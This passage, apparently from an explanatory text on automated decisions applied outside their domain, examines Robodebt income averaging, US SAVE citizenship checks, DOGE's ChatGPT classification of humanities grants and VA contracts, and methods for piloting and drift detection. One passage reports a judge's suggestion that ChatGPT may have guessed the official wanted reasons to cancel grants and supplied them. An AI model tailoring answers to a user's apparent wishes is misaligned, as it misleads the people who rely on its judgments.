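summed over the fortnights on benefit. Every term is zero if the person earned A/26 in each of those fortnights, which is what even income means. Uneven income gives the right answer only by coincidence, or when the differences don't affect the benefit, for example because earnings never exceed A$150.

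The woman's debt could also depend on the period her employer reported. If the employer had reported only the 13 fortnights she worked, averaging would have assigned no income to her time on benefit and produced no debt. But employers were free to report the whole financial year instead.

Steady pay is an especially poor assumption for people who move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the assumption is unlikely to hold for people outside standard full-time work. It is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford had written about averaging in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, found it hard to believe at the time that the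 department was doing it.

### The government's case for the scheme

Services Australia's *Program Protocol* (2017) lists the scheme's aims as saving money by finding undeclared or wrongly declared earnings, deterring others from hiding income, recovering overpayments and prosecuting where appropriate. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The 2015 budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

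Some people had been overpaid. Casual workers' pay periods often don't line up with Centrelink's fortnights, so even honest people make mistakes when they declare their earnings. The department later recalculated some of the debts by other means and found that some people had owed at least as much as it had collected from them. The data match was a reasonable way to choose files for review.

Officials also defended averaging as a last resort, for people who had been given a chance to explain the discrepancy and hadn't taken it. But many of these people had moved house, no longer had payslips or did not understand what the department wanted, and none of that made them more likely to have the steady pay that averaging assumes. The department could also have asked employers. In submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, lawyers for the applicant in one court case said that the department used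 its powers to obtain her pay details from her employer only after she had sued.

### Legal advice before and during the scheme

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that Social Services thought the plan would need new legislation. Morrison approved further work on that basis.

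By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would stay the same, which the Royal Commission found to be false. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March. The Royal Commission noted that the legislation the plan needed would have retrospectively changed the basis on which people had received benefits, and would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

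Legal advice after the launch was mixed at first. An in-house lawyer at Social Services wrote in 2017 that the department could use averaging as a last resort, but cited no statute or case. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz reached the opposite conclusion in a draft that nobody finalised or acted on. The government had used the rule for four years before it obtained a precise statement of the rule's intended domain. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had reported.

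### Complaints, tribunals and courts

Newspapers and social media carried many accounts of demonstrably wrong debts in December 2016 and January 2017, within months of the full launch. Some people had first heard about these debts from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, explained the flaw in averaging to the minister in a letter in December 2016.

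The Commonwealth Ombudsman's April 2017 report strengthened the scheme. It criticised many technical problems but concluded that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". The A$5,525 in the example above is accurate in that sense. Social Services had also given the Ombudsman a false account of why its lawyers' 2014 objections no longer applied. For the next two years, ministers cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

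People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they could work out from the notices what had happened to them. Some tribunal members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the rule for everyone else. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, and first-level decisions were unpublished, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

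Two Federal Court cases in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which avoided a ruling on averaging. The department settled the second, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged tax data that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement was formalised, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

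### Why high collections hid the error

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, or 88% of those it had pursued. An official who saw only that percentage might reasonably have thought most of the debts were real.

A payment is evidence of a debt only if people who owe nothing usually refuse to pay. Many people could not refuse because the government deducted money from their benefits, kept their tax refunds or took funds from their bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Others paid because they couldn't find old payslips, or because they assumed that a government department would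 not make such a mistake.

The department could easily have run a better test by drawing a few hundred debts at random, obtaining the payslips from employers and recalculating each debt. Instead it launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the 2015 pilot. A warning eventually came when savings fell well short of the forecast. The Royal Commission attributed the shortfall partly to the cost of extra staff and partly to an overestimate of the number and size of the debts.

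### Refunds, settlements and integrity findings

In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on debts based on averaged income and to cancel the rest. An initial class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021, added A$112 million, including legal costs.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations include publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and considering a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules would have helped, but critics already understood the averaging by the end of 2016, and the scheme ran for almost three more years. The recommendations to publish significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention address that delay more directly.

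In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission also referred six people for investigation. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four of corruption. One of the four was Morrison, who, according to the Royal Commission, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. The investigators did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

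The class action also reopened because documents made public by the Royal Commission supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled before that claim went to trial, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which appears to include the debts it refunded or cancelled.

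Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. People receive nothing if the department calculated their debts from income details they supplied in reply to a Robodebt letter. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. Individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

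## A benefits database used to check voters' citizenship

The annual earnings data used in Robodebt were correct for income tax but misleading for fortnightly benefits. US election officials have had a similar problem with citizenship records since 2025, when many states began checking their voter rolls with the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE). Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that benefits agencies could verify the immigration status of noncitizen applicants. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it.

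SAVE matches records and involves no machine learning. It has no training data, score or threshold. According to the Fair Elections Center, a voting rights group, it looks people up in records that agencies hold for other reasons and keeps no data of its own. Its answer is therefore correct only if it finds the right person's record and that record is up to date.

For nearly four decades, SAVE mainly searched DHS's own immigration records, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Agencies checked one person at a time, generally using a number DHS had assigned them, and then decided eligibility themselves. Election offices could also use SAVE but rarely did. They had to pay for each query and seldom had voters' DHS numbers, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and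 Orey, 2026).

### The 2025 overhaul

In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. On May 22 DHS launched an expanded SAVE that let officials upload thousands of voter records at once and search by Social Security number or its last four digits.

The expanded system also searches the Social Security Administration's master file. This file contains names, dates and places of birth, death records and citizenship entries, according to the trial court's ruling in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026). The file covers most Americans, including people born in the US, for whom DHS usually has no immigration record. USCIS later added passport data from the State Department.

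A senior USCIS official said in a recording that the team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained the recording and published their joint investigation in February 2026.

### How a naturalized citizen comes to be flagged

Most of the known errors involve people born abroad who later became citizens. They typically arise like this:

1. An immigrant gets a Social Security number, and the Social Security Administration records that the person is not a citizen.
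2. The person becomes a citizen some years later. The Social Security Administration doesn't require people to report this, because it doesn't necessarily affect their benefits, so the old entry can remain.
3. The person registers to vote and truthfully declares that they are a citizen.
4. The state uploads its voter roll to SAVE. DHS passes the details to the Social Security Administration, which finds the person's entry and returns the old status.
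5. DHS searches other databases for newer information. Its own records are among the most accurate, but it needs the person's DHS number to search them and can't always find it.
6. If the search turns up nothing newer, the state gets a result that does not confirm citizenship. DHS tells election officials to ask the voter for proof.

A check can match the right name, date of birth and number and still return the wrong citizenship status. The Social Security Administration had warned that its citizenship information was accurate for its own programs, but "if used later for other purposes, it may not be current". Correcting an entry can also be difficult. One of the League of Women Voters members in the court case, a citizen living in Virginia, tried and failed to update their Social Security record before the November 2025 elections.

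A benefits applicant can deal with an outdated record more easily than a voter can. The applicant expects questions and can give the office a DHS number or a naturalization certificate. A voter in a bulk search doesn't know the check is happening. The first notice may be a letter demanding proof of citizenship, which the voter might overlook or never receive.

An old entry is also much weaker evidence on a voter roll than in the general population. Suppose that the Social Security file lists 100,000 residents of a state as noncitizens, and that 30,000 of them have since become citizens. The entry is correct for 70% of these residents. Now suppose that 18,000 of the new citizens have registered to vote, and that 70 noncitizens have registered by mistake. Among registered voters with this entry, the share who are citizens is

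18,000 / (18,000 + 70) = 99.6%

This is label shift, because noncitizens are far rarer among registered voters than among residents with such an entry. DHS's search of other databases is supposed to clear the citizens. But even if it cleared 99.9% of them, 18 citizens would still be flagged alongside the 70 noncitizens, so about one flag in five would be wrong.

### Results from the states

SAVE has flagged a tiny share of the voters it has checked. The Texas and seven-state figures in this table come from ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, and the Louisiana figure comes from FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026). The 26-state figure comes from the federal government, as quoted in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

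| | Voters checked | Flagged as potential noncitizens | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | More than 18 million | 2,724 | 0.015% |
| Louisiana | 2.96 million | 403 | 0.014% |
| Seven states with published results, February 2026 | About 35 million | About 4,200 | 0.01% |
| 26 states, September 2026 | More than 65 million | 28,635 | 0.04% |

These figures would not support President Trump's claim that millions of noncitizens are on the rolls even if every flag were correct, and many were wrong. By February 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune had found at least 87 wrongly flagged citizens across 29 Texas counties. In some small counties, most of the people flagged were citizens. In Moore County, for example, six of the 11 were.

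Missouri checked only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to doubt. SAVE initially identified more than 1,200 people as noncitizens in seven of the state's largest counties. After USCIS gained access to passport data, the state issued shorter lists in January 2026. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 people to 133, and Boone County's fell from 74 to 33. One of the people removed from the Boone County list was a man whom the county clerk's staff had helped register to vote at his naturalization ceremony.

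In Utah, SAVE spared election staff from examining some 62,000 files, but very few of the people it failed to clear were confirmed as noncitizens. The state first compared its 2 million voters with driver's license records, which left 71,314 people whose citizenship was unclear. SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, and staff reduced it to 486 by examining the remaining files. In January 2026 the state announced that it had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. A further audit in April found 27 noncitizens and another 25 people who were probably noncitizens.

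### What remains unknown about the error rate

At least 87 of the 2,724 people flagged in Texas, or about 3%, were citizens. The true number may be higher because some counties had not investigated their lists and some voters had not answered their letters. In the 97 counties that had made checks and supplied data, more than 5% of flagged voters had proved their citizenship.

In Denton County, north of Dallas, SAVE flagged 84 voters, and officials established the status of 26. Twelve were citizens. The other 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. The share of wrong flags is therefore between 14% (12 of 84) and 83% (70 of 84, if all 58 of the remaining voters were citizens). The county's elections administrator removed voters who missed the deadline to prove their citizenship, as the state had instructed, but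 feared that some were eligible. Counting every removal as a confirmed noncitizen would make SAVE look more accurate than it was, much as Robodebt's collections made its debts look real.

The best estimate so far comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that published the first systematic study on December 7, 2026. It found that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that 22% of those flagged were citizens, according to *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026). The think tank considers the true share "likely higher". The detailed data come from only four jurisdictions, according to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026). Nobody knows whether the 22% rate holds nationally, but if it did, about 6,300 of the 28,635 people flagged would be citizens.

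The 22% is a share of the people flagged, although Nissenbaum's article describes it as one in five voters. As a share of everyone checked, it comes to about one voter in 25,000. That lower rate is somewhat reassuring for a state deciding whether to screen its roll, but a clerk deciding whether to cancel a flagged voter's registration needs the 22% figure.

An overall accuracy figure is little help to that clerk. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Rosemary Jenks, policy director at the Immigration Accountability Project and a supporter of SAVE, called a 98% accuracy rate good for a government program. But a 2% error rate among 65 million voters would mean 1.3 million errors, about 45 times the number of people flagged, so the figure must measure something other than the share of voters wrongly flagged. The number of noncitizens SAVE misses is also uncertain, because states generally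 investigate only the people it does not clear.

### Who has to find the mistakes

DHS says states are responsible for how they use the results. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, acknowledged to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the system can't always find the latest status of people born abroad. He said that when SAVE can't verify someone's citizenship, the state must decide whether that person belongs on the roll. He also denied that USCIS had launched the new version recklessly or without testing.

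Many state officials accept this arrangement. The Associated Press (2026) reported that several secretaries of state, who oversee elections in most states, have said the overhaul made SAVE more useful as one tool among others. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that no system is completely accurate, and his office said results need careful review before anyone acts on them. On this view, the process is working when a follow-up check clears a citizen who was flagged.

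This is a reasonable defence if the follow-up comes before the voter loses anything, but often it did not. Missouri told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while it was still verifying the results. Texas sent its list to the counties without first consulting its driver's license agency, which keeps proof of citizenship for people who register to vote there. Potter County asked the agency and learned that three of its nine flagged voters had already supplied proof. Texas also told clerks to remove people who did not reply, so, as with Robodebt, the individual had to disprove the government's record.

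A wrong flag could also lead to a criminal investigation. Broderick told a conference that when SAVE flags voters as noncitizens, DHS receives their cases for possible investigation, since falsely claiming citizenship to register is a crime.

Local election administrators have been the most sceptical. About 70 Missouri clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state's House of Representatives that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls. Brianna Lennon, the Boone County clerk, said she would welcome reliable data but would not remove voters purely because SAVE had flagged them. Even Texas's secretary of state, Jane Nelson, who praised SAVE as a "critically important data set", asked USCIS in an April 2026 letter to make sure it was using the most accurate data. The legal nonprofit Democracy Forward obtained the letter and shared it with Votebeat, a news organisation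 that covers elections. Nelson also warned that state driver's license records sometimes list the wrong citizenship status, so checking a second database doesn't remove the problem entirely. Texas had already run into this problem in 2019, when it abandoned an effort based on state data that had misidentified thousands of citizens.

### The court rulings and the position in December 2026

The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several individual citizens sued in September 2025. They argue that the agencies unlawfully turned SAVE into a national citizenship database using data known to be unreliable, according to the League's *Federal Judge Shuts Down Trump-Vance Voter Purge Database*. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to halt the system that November because the plaintiffs could not name any naturalized citizen whose registration had been harmed, The Washington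 Times (2025) reported.

By the following summer, Texas had required members of the League to prove their citizenship and had cancelled some of their registrations. On June 22, 2026, Judge Sooknanan set the overhaul aside. She ruled that it violated the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records, and the Privacy Act, which restricts how agencies share personal data and use it for new purposes. She also ruled that adopting the new system was arbitrary. In July, however, a different federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement.

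The D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 against suspending Sooknanan's ruling during the government's appeal, but the US Supreme Court suspended it on September 25, with three justices dissenting. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election but allows inquiries into individual voters. The majority reasoned that the ruling was preventing the government from helping with those inquiries. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that the majority had ignored the possible harm to recently naturalized citizens.

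States can therefore use the expanded SAVE as of December 2026, but its legality is undecided. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's order in *No. 26A308*, the suspension ends automatically if the Court declines to hear the case, and otherwise lasts until the Court issues its judgment. *The Supreme Court is hearing another big voting rights case* (Hupka, 2026) reports that the Court also scheduled arguments for December 8 in a separate case about Arizona's proof-of-citizenship rules, which could change how states maintain their voter rolls.

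The Bipartisan Policy Center recommends keeping SAVE as a first screen and carefully checking every person it flags. For the longer term, it suggests that Congress add citizenship checks to a system that the Social Security Administration built in 2004 to verify new voters. That would give election offices a tool with a clear legal basis. But if the new checks relied on the same citizenship entries, they would wrongly flag naturalized citizens for the same reason.

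### Child benefit and border records in the UK

The UK tax authority, HMRC, made a similar mistake with travel records. In 2025 it stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because border data appeared to show that a parent had left the country and not come back. The data often lacked the return journey. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown home through Dublin and crossed the land border, where there are no routine passport checks. HMRC later reinstated payments to thousands of families. It already held payroll tax records that could have shown that many of these parents were still working in the UK, just as the Texas driver's license agency already held proof of citizenship for some flagged voters.

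## Language models prompted to sort grants, contracts and job applicants

Unlike SAVE, which can return only what an agency has already recorded about a person, a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT will answer almost any question about almost any text. An official can therefore make a classifier in minutes by typing an instruction, called a prompt. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President, used this method to classify humanities grants and contracts for veterans' health care.

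### The prompt as the specification

The labelled messages that train an older toxicity filter also define its intended domain, and a website that can get hold of them can compare them with its own comments. A prompted model has no labelled collection for the task. Its developer trained it on an enormous and mostly undisclosed body of text, and the user's instruction takes the place of the examples. For a text x, the model in effect returns

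label = the answer y with the highest p(y | prompt, x)

Each prompt produces a different classifier from the same model weights. If an official changes "is this about" to "does this relate at all to", more texts will probably get a "Yes", and the official has no measured error rate for either version.

Distribution shift is harder to define for a prompted language model, because nobody trained it on a distribution P(X, Y) of cases and labels for the task. The institution therefore has no training cases to compare its own with, and the model's answers are just as fluent when it is unsuited to the question. Something like concept shift can be present from the first day, because the model applies a word as its training text used it, and the official may mean something else by it.

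Prompting also has advantages. An agency doesn't need thousands of labelled examples, and a capable model can take into account a whole document instead of a few telltale words. Outsiders can also read a prompt, while they can't learn much from reading millions of weights. In the humanities case, the entire specification was only a few sentences long, so a judge could see all of it.

### How humanities grants reached the termination list

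The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching. In early April 2025 DOGE terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Two documents from the resulting lawsuits describe how DOGE did this: federal judge McMahon's ruling of May 7, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, and a 2026 brief by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and other plaintiffs, *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The brief presents one side's case, but it quotes the government's own spreadsheets and testimony.

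On his first day in office, President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), without defining the term. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium or low for its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". They marked a grant "N/A" if they saw no connection.

DOGE then sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh to the NEH. Neither had experience of the humanities or of awarding grants. Before they first met the NEH's leaders on March 12, Fox searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Fox says he later discarded this list, but McMahon counts the keyword searches among the methods DOGE used to choose grants. ACLS points out that Fox emailed himself the spreadsheet on April 3, though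 this proves only that he had kept it.

Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants that DOGE could terminate among those that staff had rated N/A. According to ACLS, he submitted 1,162 descriptions, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a factual reply of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation.

Every "Yes" therefore contradicted an agency employee. The answers could still have been right, since staff may have been reluctant to mark grants from their own programmes. But Fox had a human label for every case and could have looked into the disagreements.

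### What the prompt left out

Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and testified that he didn't know how the model understood the term. The words "at all" in the prompt also set a very low threshold, because even a faint connection made "Yes" a truthful answer. The prompt allowed only two answers, with no option for descriptions that gave too little information to judge.

A language model writes its reply in order, so a model that has to begin with "Yes" or "No" writes the label before the explanation. Unless it has already reasoned in text the user doesn't see, the explanation justifies an answer it has already given. DOGE's spreadsheets nevertheless listed these explanations as the "DEI Rationale" for each grant.

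ChatGPT received only the short project descriptions in an NEH spreadsheet. Cavanaugh confirmed that he and Fox didn't read the applications, the projects' websites or the assessments NEH staff wrote when the grants were awarded, though he thought the descriptions were thorough. An application would have explained a project's methods and purpose, whereas a description of a few lines contains little besides the topic and some promotional language. Many applicants describe their work as "inclusive" or of benefit to "communities".

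One of the projects McMahon lists, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how plastics companies persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the tag "#DEI". The explanation summarizes the project fairly but has nothing to do with DEI.

The other was a whaling museum's plan for a new pavilion to house a full-size whale skeleton. The museum promised visitors an "inclusive" experience in its description, and ChatGPT repeated the word in its explanation and described this as "aligned with DEI principles". The model seems to have relied on a surface cue, as the toxicity filters did with words such as "black" and "attack" in chess comments.

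ChatGPT gave different answers for two similar projects. A discussion series on Chinese American veterans got a "Yes" because it recognised their contributions. A reading programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas got a "No" because, ChatGPT said, it "focuses on veterans". Both answers are right if DEI means any attention to an ethnic minority, but both should probably have been "No" if it means preferential treatment. The prompt doesn't specify which meaning Fox wanted.

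McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to terminate grants, and supplied them. This is possible, but the West Texas answer shows that the model didn't agree every time. An undefined term and the phrase "at all" would explain most of the strange results on their own.

### From an answer to a termination

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a new spreadsheet and combined them with the staff ratings. Each grant had a "Yes" in the "Yes / No DEI?" column, and the next column contained either ChatGPT's explanation or a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. Fox also marked as DEI the grants that staff had flagged, although ACLS found no evidence that the agency's leaders had made a final decision about them.

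This spreadsheet listed 1,057 grants that staff or ChatGPT had flagged. Neither document gives ChatGPT's own count, but a rough estimate is possible. DOGE terminated 1,477 grants and kept about 40, for a total of about 1,517. Subtracting the 1,057 leaves about 460 that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, though ACLS puts this number at roughly 400. If all of these were N/A grants for which ChatGPT answered "No", it answered "Yes" for roughly 700 to 760 of the 1,162 descriptions.

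| How DOGE came to terminate the grant | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Staff had seen a connection with DEI or a related subject | 300 to 360 |
| Staff had rated it N/A, but ChatGPT answered "Yes" | 700 to 760 |
| Neither had flagged it, but the Biden administration had awarded it | About 420 |

ACLS reports that DOGE had terminated 97% of active grants by April 3, counting all three routes. By the estimate above, ChatGPT flagged 60% to 66% of the descriptions it received.

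The last row of the table also shows that the wrong answers can have done only limited harm. Of the 460 or so grants that nobody had flagged, DOGE kept about 40, so it terminated more than 90% of the grants for which ChatGPT had answered "No". Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" did remove a grant's small chance of being kept. But the history of plastics would probably have lost its money either way. For most of these grants, ChatGPT's answer changed only the recorded reason for the termination.

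Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, noticed the errors in time. On April 1 he urged Fox to spare every project whose "DEI Rationale" showed no real connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. When lawyers later showed him the rationale for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, he said it "mischaracterizes the grant".

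### Wrong labels and unlawful aims

McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful for three reasons, none of which depends on ChatGPT having made mistakes. DOGE had violated the First Amendment by punishing grant holders for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection with the Biden administration. It had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to terminate. Congress had also never given DOGE any authority over NEH grants.

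On this reasoning, the legal problem was the standard used to select grants for termination, so a more accurate classifier would not have made the terminations lawful. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in Louisiana. ChatGPT called the film DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, testifying that the film was "focused on a singular race", while McDonald did not think it was DEI at all. ChatGPT's answer was therefore correct by Fox's standard.

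The government said the terminations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It argued that it did not have to subsidise every kind of speech, that elected leaders may set priorities for federal programmes, and that a dispute over cancelled grants belonged in the court that hears contract claims against the United States. The argument about priorities has some force for future awards, and McMahon left a new administration free to fund different work within the law. But DOGE cancelled grants that had already been awarded, using criteria that Congress had not enacted.

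The government also argued that any viewpoint-based classification came from ChatGPT and not from the government. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the model's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation.

The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) mentions an appeal with oral argument scheduled for May 29, 2026. That appeal, which the scholarly associations brought over closed NEH offices and programmes, doesn't challenge the ruling on the grants.

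### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

Also in 2025, a DOGE software engineer with no background in health care wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program sent the text of each contract to a language model and prompted it to say whether the contract was "munchable", the engineer's term for contracts the department could do without. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis of it that June.

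The prompt was much longer and clearer than Fox's, and it gave some criteria. For example, contracts that directly supported patient care were not munchable, but contracts for services that the department's own staff could easily perform were. The model couldn't apply all of them. A contract doesn't show whether a hospital has employees with the time and skill to take over the work, so its answers on that point were guesses.

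The program also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages, so anything later, such as a detailed list of services, could not affect the answer. ProPublica found that the model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. It could not determine how much the program had influenced those decisions, and the department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. The engineer acknowledged mistakes and said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended.

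### Résumés containing the word "officer"

In January 2026 NBC News reported a similar mistake in recruitment at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was trying to hire 10,000 officers quickly. The agency used an AI tool to find applicants with police experience, who could take a four-week online course. Other recruits were supposed to spend eight weeks at a training academy. According to two unnamed law enforcement officials, the tool treated the word "officer" on a résumé as a sign of police experience, so it sorted into the short course people who had worked as compliance officers or had written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

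The two officials, who are the only sources for this account, said that the tool had classified most of the new applicants as experienced, and that ICE discovered the mistake in the autumn, after some recruits had already gone to field offices. NBC News didn't establish whether the tool was a language model or a simpler filter, so the case is weaker evidence about prompting than the other two. A language model can usually tell a compliance officer from a police officer if it is prompted to consider the person's duties, but it may make the same error as a keyword search if it is prompted only to check whether the applicant has been an "officer".

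### How much the wording changes the labels

Experiments suggest that small changes to their instructions could have given these agencies quite different lists. In *What's in a Prompt?*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) had three language models that are now old label texts for toxicity, sentiment and two other qualities, and varied features of the prompt such as whether it included a definition. Minor changes sometimes greatly altered how often each label was assigned, and the best prompt design varied by task.

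*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences for research by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and a range of plausible prompts, then testing hypotheses on the resulting labels. About one hypothesis in three led to a wrong conclusion with the best models of the time, and about half did with small models.

Adding a definition to a prompt like Fox's doesn't always help, as Chance and Chang found with reclaimed slurs. If Fox had defined DEI as "preferential treatment of a group", ChatGPT would still have had to judge whether a book about one group counts as preferential treatment of it.

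### What a labelled pilot sample would have shown

Before using a prompt, an institution can test it on a small random sample of cases that people have labelled carefully. For the humanities grants, two NEH programme officers could have read the full applications behind 100 of the 1,162 descriptions and decided independently which projects involved DEI.

They would have had to agree on a definition before starting. Their disagreements would have revealed cases where the definition was unclear, such as the Colfax documentary. A "Yes" that neither could defend, as with the history of plastics, would have counted as a plain error by the model.

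Suppose that 5% of the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A, or 58 grants, really did involve DEI, and that ChatGPT found every one of them. With about 700 "Yes" answers, the positive predictive value would be

58 / 700 = 8%

In a sample of 100, ChatGPT would have answered "Yes" about 60 times, and about five of those answers would have been correct. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct flags is wide, from about 4% to 18%. Even 18% is far too low to justify cancelling grants based on a "Yes". This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed 5%. If staff had missed four times as many cases, two thirds of the flags would still have been wrong.

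Fox could have run other checks on the same 100 grants. He could have replaced "relate at all to" with "have as its main purpose" and counted how many answers changed, which requires no labels. He could also have submitted the full applications and compared the results with those from the short descriptions. At Veterans Affairs, comparing 20 contract values with the department's accounts would probably have exposed the $34 million error. At ICE, a recruiter could have read 50 of the résumés the tool had marked as showing police experience.

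A pilot is less likely to find rare errors than common ones. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 100 cases that is 3%, or about 35 of the 1,162 grants. A pilot also doesn't measure the error rate on later cases if applicants change how they write or the developer replaces the model while keeping the same prompt.

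## Detecting that a system has left its domain

A pilot sample measures how well a system works at the time of the test. The mix of cases, the records or the meaning of the outcome may change later. An institution can look for signs of these changes in the system's inputs and answers long before it knows the true outcomes.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

The simplest check compares a sample of the records the developer tested the system on with a sample of incoming records. A two-sample test calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution.

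For a single numerical feature, such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If F_old(z) is the share of old patients aged z or younger, and F_new(z) is the same share among new patients, the test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 40% of the old patients and 55% of the new ones are 60 or younger, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance alone produces a D above 0.06 only about 5% of the time, so this difference is almost certainly real.

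A hospital record has many features, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, giving 0.1%, which raises the gap needed for an alarm from 0.06 to about 0.09.

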